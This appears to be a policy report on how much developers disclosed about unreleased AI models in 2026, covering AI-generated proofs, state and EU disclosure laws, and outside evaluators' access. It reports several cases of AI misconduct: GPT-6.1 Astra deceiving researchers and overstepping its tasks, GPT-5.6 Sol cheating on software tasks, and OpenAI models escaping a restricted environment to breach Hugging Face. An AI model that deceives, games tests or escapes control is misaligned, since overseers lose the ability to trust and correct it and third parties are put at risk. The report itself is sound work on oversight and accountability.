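PSI's system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gave two reasons for believing the proof before understanding it: Lean had certified it, and human experts had already worked through it. Four of those experts, from MIT and Stanford, wrote their own explanation.

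凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story, reports that PSI did not name the model and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quoted PSI's description when covering the proof in his newsletter, which seems to be the closest thing to a confirmation from Anthropic.

There are at least three possibilities for the "non-public" model PSI had. It may have been Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had announced in September but not opened to the public; an early copy of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced later in November; or a model that Anthropic has still not announced. Aaronson calls it "an internal Claude model", which makes Mythos 5.1 less likely but doesn't settle which of the others it was.

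Aaronson also revealed that PSI had shared the news in confidence several weeks earlier, so PSI must have been using the model by about October. This was partner access, but neither company seems to have published the terms. It also shows a weakness in the exclusive definition of internal deployment, because the model was no longer exclusive to Anthropic once Anthropic let PSI use it, even if Anthropic's own staff used it as before.

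#### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be stretched and bent into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed exotic spheres, which are spaces for which this is impossible.

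OpenAI also released a Lean proof of the central claim, that at least one exotic sphere exists. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that this proof takes a different route from the main paper and does not cover everything in the full set of roughly 465 pages, such as the claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. OpenAI said it had not run the Lean checks when it added the files to its public collection. It described the material as unpolished research output and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain problems.

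Outsiders could run the checks themselves. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported the next day that, according to a separate public build, Lean had accepted the central theorem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) began instead by examining whether the statement in the Lean file matches the real conjecture, without hidden assumptions. A person has to judge this, because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the given statement. The auditors also saved an exact copy of the release, so OpenAI could not change the files unnoticed.

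All six papers list "OpenAI" as their only author. For the quantum proof, by contrast, PSI's David Turturean reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness, even though AI models had written the mathematical statements, the first draft and the formal proof.

### What a proof can't show about a model

The public record on the three models is thin.

| | 3SUM | Aaronson–Ambainis | Four-dimensional Poincaré |
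|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2026 | 5 October | 6 November | 4 December |
| Description of the model | Internal Anthropic model | Non-public Anthropic model | Internal OpenAI model |
| Access terms | None known | None known for PSI | None known |
| Cost of the work | None known | None known; the first proof came on day three | None known |
| Safety assessment | None known | None known | None known |
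| How outsiders can check the mathematics | By reading the paper | With Lean, or by reading the experts' explanation | With Lean for the central claim; by reading the papers for the rest |

A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what produced it, so a correct proof is excellent evidence for the mathematical result but limited evidence about a model. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't reveal whether a person supplied the key idea, how many attempts failed, or whether the model named in the announcement did the work. Outsiders depend on the people who ran the model for that information.

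The cost of a result affects what it implies about a model's ability. A model that finds a proof in one cheap attempt is more worrying, or more useful, than one that needs thousands of copies working for days. PSI reported using several "instances" of the model, but its announcement doesn't seem to give their number or cost. Aaronson did not know how much of the success was due to PSI's own system and how much to the model. If most of it was due to PSI's system, the proof is weaker evidence of what Anthropic was holding back.

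Published successes are also a biased sample. Aaronson was surprised that this conjecture was missing from a large batch of solved problems that OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier. He wondered whether it was much harder than the rest, since OpenAI had surely tried it. That is a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't check it because developers rarely publish which problems their models failed to solve. The private variants on Arena's leaderboard raised the same difficulty.

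None of this means the work was dangerous. Proving theorems is about as harmless as any use of a powerful model, and Anthropic may have assessed the model carefully before letting PSI use it. Developers also have a fair commercial reason to keep a product's name quiet until launch. But that reason no longer applies after launch, and OpenRouter showed in 2025 that a host can easily reveal afterwards which model was behind a code name. Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for these proofs by adding the model's name and snapshot to the record once it is public. They could also publish a short statement now on whether they had completed a safety assessment and who besides their own staff had access.

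### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved

Developers usually publish a system card when they launch a model, so they may never publish one for a model that fails its safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be an example.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

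The press gave a more specific account. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. A model that oversteps its instructions can do more damage when nobody is supervising it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had missed safety standards.

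OpenAI does not appear to have published the test results, the standard that the model missed, or how far it fell short. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, while the newspapers' account of deception sounds more serious. Both could be accurate if OpenAI's standard is strict, but nobody outside the company can tell without the scores. Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April, although it was also withholding that model from the public.

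It is also unclear whether OpenAI stopped using the model internally. Cancelling a launch protects customers, but a model that deceives researchers could do at least as much harm inside the company, where it may have access to research code and training data. Stix and colleagues proposed a card before internal deployment for cases like this. It would have given staff and officials a document even though the model never launched.

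OpenAI had a decent argument for saying little about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was unfinished, its developers may have been trying to fix it, and scores from an abandoned snapshot would soon have been out of date. That argument was weaker two months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compared the new model's alignment scores with those of GPT-6 Astra. Including GPT-6.1 Astra's scores would have shown what had gone wrong and whether OpenAI had fixed it.

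### What companies reported about AI in their own research

The public knew little about individual unreleased models, but the three largest developers were publishing statistics on how much of their research was being done by AI. Anthropic published its figures in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and OpenAI published its own in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. Decrypt covered Google DeepMind's October report in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

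| Developer | Main figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February | AI research and development under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March | Research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours |
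| Google DeepMind | About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute | Changes to the company's code |

These figures are far more informative than the phrase "internal model". OpenAI reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. It also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

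The three main figures can't be compared, though, because each is a share of something different. OpenAI's figure could rise because the agents improved or because staff got better at choosing which tasks to give them. Anthropic's figure depends on what its models classify as "leading" a piece of work, and a model may not assess its own contribution accurately.

Most of this information belongs in the usage category of the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, but even there it doesn't quite answer their most important question, which is about human review of changes to the training process. Google's 88% figure comes closest, but a person can steer a change without checking the result, and a company's code includes much more than the training process. Success rates also don't show what the models did when they failed, so an agent that stops and asks for help counts the same as one that deletes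 the wrong files.

This emphasis may exist because productivity figures impress customers and investors, whereas failed safety tests worry them. OpenAI gave its agents' success rates to the nearest percentage point but described GPT-6.1 Astra's safety failure in a few words. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

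Google's statements show how hard it is to interpret company claims about AI speeding up AI development. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. By late November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or the two statements may define a speed-up differently. Outsiders can't find out by rerunning the October measurement, because it relied on an internal index of capability.

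## What does the law require developers to disclose, and at which stage?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to publish a safety report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September 2026. California's law requires one when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and a model that only staff and testers have used doesn't count. New York and Illinois have adopted most of the same text, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has a different system, in which a regulator sees much more than the public does. (The US executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary arrangements.)

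### What California counts as deployment

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first of the state laws. It is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In its analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and described transparency as the bill's main tool.

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

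A computing-power threshold is harder to evade than the promises of 2023 and 2024, which let OpenAI decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". But developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers.

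Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not mention price or general availability, so one outside customer is enough. The exception is access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". SB 53 does not define "primary purpose" or make clear whether the developer's or the user's purpose matters.

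The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before deployment or at the same time. Every frontier developer has to include:

- its web address and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, languages and types of output
- the model's intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on use

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. A system card can serve as the report. If this law had applied in July 2025, and assuming Grok 4 was over the computing threshold, xAI could not lawfully have sold the model for 42 days before publishing a report.

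The required report still leaves out much of what the disclosure checklist covers.

| Checklist item | What SB 53 requires in the public report |
|---|---|
| Model identity | The model, but not the snapshot |
| Dates | A release date, but not when each group got access |
| Users | Nothing |
| Purpose | Intended uses |
| Safeguards | General restrictions on use, and steps taken under the framework |
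| Test results | Summaries, from large developers, on catastrophic risk only |
| Incidents | Nothing; serious ones go to the state in confidence |
| Next step | Nothing |

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

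An attack that a person directs closely seems to fall outside the second category. This matters for Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic restricted it mainly because people could use it to break into computers. The required summaries also cover only assessments under the developer's own framework, and Anthropic's did not include cyberattacks. SB 53 therefore probably did not require Anthropic to publish the cybersecurity results in the April system card, which were the results readers most wanted.

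### Modifications and redactions

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. SB 53 lets each large developer decide what that phrase means, but the developer must explain in its published framework how it judges whether a change is substantial, and then follow that explanation. It can revise the framework, but must publish and justify any material revision within 30 days. This sensibly avoids a rigid definition that would soon be out of date, although it also lets two companies treat the same change differently.

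Developers can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why, which lets readers see that something is missing. But the report only has to include "summaries" of the risk assessments, so a developer can often omit an awkward detail without redacting anything.

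### What California receives in confidence

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office. The three-month interval is close to the 90 days that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but the public has no right to see the summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

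SB 53 does not specify how often a developer must assess internal use. The developer describes its approach in its framework, which it must comply with. A quarterly schedule can miss a short internal stage, such as the six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. Developers must also report a model that uses deception to undermine their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

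This duty also covers internal models. Whether OpenAI had to report GPT-6.1 Astra's apparent attempts to deceive its researchers in internal tests depends on what those tests were for and how dangerous the deception was. The public would not have seen a report anyway, because incident reports are also exempt from the records law. Each year from 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature anonymised, combined information about incidents.

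### When a model enters the EU market

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The key stage is "placing on the market". *EU AI Act unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that this happens when a developer first makes a model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include access through an API, a cloud service or a chatbot on a website. A limited preview can therefore count, as it can in California.

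According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover a model used for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that approves customers' refunds would probably qualify. A model that writes code for its successor is less clear-cut, because the work contributes to a future product but may not be essential to a current one. If it does qualify, EU law applies to some models well before California requires a public report.

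Most leading developers use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta would not sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

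Signing the code gives a company a legal advantage, but it is uncertain how strong that advantage is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will assume a company following the code complies with the Act. The code, however, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### What the EU's AI Office sees

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must have its safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's specialist regulator. The developer must therefore deliver the framework no later than about a week before launch.

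The developer must also complete a full assessment of systemic risks before launch and report on it to the AI Office. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, a hypothetical developer writes a model report on its risk assessment and safeguards before launch, and updates it when the risks change materially. The developer publishes summaries of the framework and model reports "as necessary".

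That phrase leaves the developer considerable discretion, and California gives the public a firmer right to a report. But the AI Office receives fuller documents than California requires developers to give its officials. An EU regulator might know a lot about a new model while European users rely on the same system card as everyone else.

A separate chapter on transparency covers technical documentation. According to the European Commission (2025), developers provide relevant information to companies that plan to build the model into their products, and to the AI Office on request. The standard form marks who should receive each item. Partners may therefore have a right to information that ordinary users never receive.

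Enforcement is still at an early stage in late 2026. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, only on 2 August 2026. It can also demand information, gain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, two of the late cases of 2025. Developers send their documents through a confidential system, so outsiders can't see whether a report arrived late.

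### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The revision, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), defines "deploy" as California's law does and requires the same public report. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition and reporting requirement, with small changes.

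| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Access that doesn't count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same | Adds "researching" the model |
| Changing the schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer decides | The regulator must agree | The regulator's role is unclear |
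| Registration of owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain. New York's regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements.

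Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help outsiders compare models. It isn't clear when transparency reports become compulsory there, because the act sets 2028 as the start date for frameworks and audits but gives no date for the reports. A literal reading suggests January 2027, when the act takes effect, although a large developer's report refers to a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the date as 2028. The difference matters little in practice, because most developers will already have to publish the same information for California and New York.

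The most important addition is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, from 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require on-site reading and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

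These audits check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its model is safe. They could still be useful for early deployments, because an auditor checking that reports came out on time may have to decide whether a group of partners was really "evaluating" a model. The auditor would have a right to the documents needed to decide this.

Illinois requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates, as California's SB 53 already does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly describes this requirement as going beyond California's law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

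### One model in five months

Suppose a large developer releases a model called Heron over the first five months of 2028, when all four sets of rules will apply in full. The developer works in all three states, has signed the whole EU code, and used more computing power than the threshold to train Heron.

| Month and stage | Public under the three state laws | Sent to state regulators | Under the EU code | Where the text is unclear |
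|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: staff only | Nothing about Heron; the general framework is already public | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months; critical incidents | The AI Office has the framework and probably knows that Heron exists | Which internal uses put Heron on the EU market |
| 2: one outside evaluator | Nothing | As in month 1 | Probably nothing new | Whether an evaluator's access is part of a "commercial activity" |
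| 3: 20 paying partners | Transparency report, by the first day of access | As in month 1 | Model report to the AI Office; a public summary if necessary | Whether the partners are mainly using or evaluating Heron |
| 4: customised version | New report if the version is "substantially modified" | As in month 1 | Updated model report if risks have changed materially | Whether a change to safeguards alone modifies the model |
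| 5: general availability | Nothing new unless Heron has changed substantially | As in month 1 | Updated model report if risks have changed materially | Whether the "release date" falls in month 3 or month 5 |

The partners are third parties, and their payment suggests that they want the model for their own work. If they do, the developer owes the public a report in month three, two months before general availability. Whether the model has also reached the EU market by then depends on where the partners are. If all 20 are American and use Heron only in the United States, the model may not reach that market until month five.

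In the report for month three, the developer would not have to name the partners, give their number or explain how it chose them. It also would not have to include their contracts, because a special rule for 20 customers is not a "generally applicable" restriction. A confidentiality clause like the one in Project Glasswing could therefore remain private.

What the developer must disclose in month four depends on how it customised Heron. If it trained Heron further, as OpenAI did to make GPT-5.4-Cyber, its own framework determines whether the change is substantial. If it only switched off a classifier, it could argue that it has not modified the model, because the state laws define a frontier model by its training.

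EU law treats customised versions differently. METR's template quotes Commission guidelines under which a developer's later work on the same trained base is part of the same model's "lifecycle" and does not create a new model. But the template has the developer reassess the risks when either the model's abilities or its configuration changes materially. A version with weaker safeguards should therefore get the AI Office's attention, even if its weights are the same. A customer who customises a model takes on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

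Versions made for governments may be even harder to learn about. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If Heron's customised version were for an intelligence agency, a secrecy clause in the contract could override the duty to report.

The laws require the public report at first deployment, so the developer may not have to publish anything further by month five. This timing protects early users, but the developer has no duty to explain what it learned from the preview. OpenAI may have done more than California required when it published a second system card for GPT-5.6 at general availability, unless the changes since June were substantial under OpenAI's framework.

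### Is the evaluation exception a loophole?

Without an exception for evaluators, the rules would be self-defeating. A large developer's report must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but if giving them access triggered the report, the developer would have to publish it before they had found anything. Some companies would respond by testing later or only in-house. The exception protects the kind of access that led to METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks and to the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks. Confidential testing also makes it easier to abandon a model after a bad result, because the developer hasn't yet promised it to anyone.

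The exception could also cover many other releases. It doesn't limit the number of users, how long they have access or what they pay, and developers don't have to tell the state when they rely on it. Nearly every preview involves some testing. Google called its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a way to get feedback, and OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview partly to test safeguards. Visitors to Arena's website evaluate unreleased models, though many may only want an answer.

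The word "primary" rules out the broader claims to the exception. A company that pays for a model and runs it on its own code is mainly using it, even if the developer also learns something. OpenAI published a system card on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, so it did not try to use the exception to delay one.

Project Glasswing is a harder case. Many partners used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before its card came out, and Anthropic had described its early customers as testing the model. If testing was their main purpose, Anthropic owed no report until the wider launch, but if they were mainly fixing their own software, the report was late. The public can't tell which purpose was the main one without knowing more about the contracts and what the partners did.

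Physical Superintelligence's use of a "non-public Anthropic model" to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture may also fall outside the disclosure exceptions. Even the wider Illinois exception covers only "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model", and the company was using the model to research something else. Unless the model already had a card, Anthropic would need to show that Physical Superintelligence was mainly testing the model and that the proof was a by-product.

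The exception is worth keeping, but developers should have to leave a record when they use it. They could send the regulator a short confidential notice giving the date of first outside access, the number of users, the purpose, and whether users may run the model in live products. Competitors would learn nothing from the notice, and the regulator could question a claimed evaluation that had hundreds of paying participants. New York's regulator might be able to require this without a new law, because it can add reporting duties.

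### Who can act on a missing report?

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

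New York and Illinois expressly bar members of the public from suing over violations. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that California's law contains no such bar, though only the Attorney General can seek penalties under it. Employees in California can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

Critics doubted from the start that the state could enforce much. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without independent verification, the law might be enforced only in "fairly egregious" cases. The group quoted the expert report that inspired SB 53, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

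That criticism is more convincing about a report's contents than about its timing. When a model is on public sale, anyone can compare its launch date with the date of the report. It is much harder to show that a risk summary is misleading, or that a developer gave customers a model nobody else had heard of. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Proving a violation would usually require internal documents or a witness. For now, the most likely witnesses are employees who work on these risks. California protects them if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

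## What do partners, outside evaluators and transparency rankings add?

Early-access partners and outside evaluators use models before general availability, so they, like employees, may know more about a model than its developer has published. But they usually need the developer's permission to publish what they find. Academic researchers also rank companies by how much they disclose, although the rankings cover only what is already public.

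### Early-access partners

On 11 November 2026, Parloa, a Berlin company that makes AI agents for customer service, announced that it had joined OpenAI's programme for testing unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *Parloa Joins OpenAI’s Early Model Testing Program as Deal Expands* (2026), engineers from the two companies will meet in person several times to work on the agents' speed, reliability and cost. Parloa also expects a listing on OpenAI's marketplace, where large companies could find its product. The announcement left out which models Parloa would test, the testing schedule and the commercial terms.

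Parloa was an obvious choice because it already used OpenAI's models in testing and in live voice services. A developer can learn a lot from a company that uses its models for real work every day. But such a company depends on the developer, and is unlikely to criticise it in public while hoping for a marketplace listing.

Early-access programmes vary a lot in size. GPT-5.5 reportedly had nearly 200 early-access partners before its release in April 2026, while the GPT-5.6 preview two months later had about 20. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published its contracts with commercial partners. The confidentiality rule for Project Glasswing's partners, for example, became public only through the press.

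The public therefore hears from partners mostly in launch posts, where the developer chooses the quotations. Lovable's testimonial for GPT-5.6, for example, comes from work on a real product, which benchmarks often represent badly, but a sentence or two of praise doesn't give another company enough detail to repeat the test. Choosing quotations also creates the same bias as choosing the best of many Arena scores. If only one partner in ten was impressed, a developer with 200 partners would still have 20 testimonials to choose from.

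Partners have reasons not to complain, so their complaints are better evidence than their praise. Cloudflare's warning about false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview is one example. Developers could make partner programmes more informative by publishing the number of partners, the problems they reported, and the changes that followed.

### How long do evaluators get?

Outside evaluators set out to find faults, so their reports are usually more informative than testimonials. But developers have often given them very little time. The table draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. To compile it, miclchen used an AI model to search system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the results. The last row comes from OpenAI's July system card.

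| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | One week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
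| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four unnamed organisations, testing safeguards | More than a month |

Some of these figures are days of access and others are days of work. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The list also leaves out models with no published testing time, so it may not be typical of the industry.

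Even so, most of the periods are short by the standard of the EU's code of practice, which treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays. METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before release, but it isn't clear whether its access lasted until release day, and its preliminary results were due about a week before that day.

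Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. It received one snapshot on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic reported this in the system card, so readers knew not to assume that the model had passed Apollo's tests. If the card had not mentioned Apollo, readers could not have learned from it that an assessment was missing.

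A short test can reveal problems, but it offers limited reassurance when it finds none. The UK AI Security Institute got further through Claude Fable 5's safeguards after two more days of work, and might have got further still with a month.

### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI published parts of its contracts with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for written approval, and OpenAI says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

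The definition of a "non-public model" matters most for early deployments. It covers any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed date of publication. The model's outputs and any work the assessor produced with it are also confidential. An assessor who tested an early snapshot may therefore need permission to publish those results even after the finished model is on sale. If OpenAI abandons a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the results could stay confidential. In one of the excerpts, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets.

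OpenAI also decides what appears in its system cards, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A card's summary of an outside test is OpenAI's account, so the evaluator's own report is the better source when there is one.

There is little public evidence that OpenAI has used its power of approval to suppress bad results. METR (2025) described one review in detail after examining OpenAI's method for estimating the dangers of gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. METR wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove one reference. The deleted passage compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to define its risk thresholds clearly. OpenAI treats pre-release drafts as confidential, which is ordinary commercial practice, but in this case the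 deletion removed evidence of how the company had responded to criticism.

This evidence has a weakness, because an evaluator might not be free to disclose that OpenAI had blocked its report. According to the contract excerpts, an assessor must keep the agreement's own terms confidential.

### Evaluators inside the company

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them.

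METR had already tried testing that wasn't tied to a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the internal models of four leading developers, and METR could read the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Testing at release would have missed this period, when Anthropic's staff had begun using Claude Mythos Preview but the public had not yet heard of it.

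After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give them desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's official plan, published ten days later, named no evaluators and set no terms of access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document published with the plan, whose principles for the work include time for a developer to fix problems before publication and a right to request redactions.

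#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

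The first report showed how much that power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, because a public account of what best speeds up AI research could make the risk worse.

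METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they are relying on METR's judgement, though they can't check it. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

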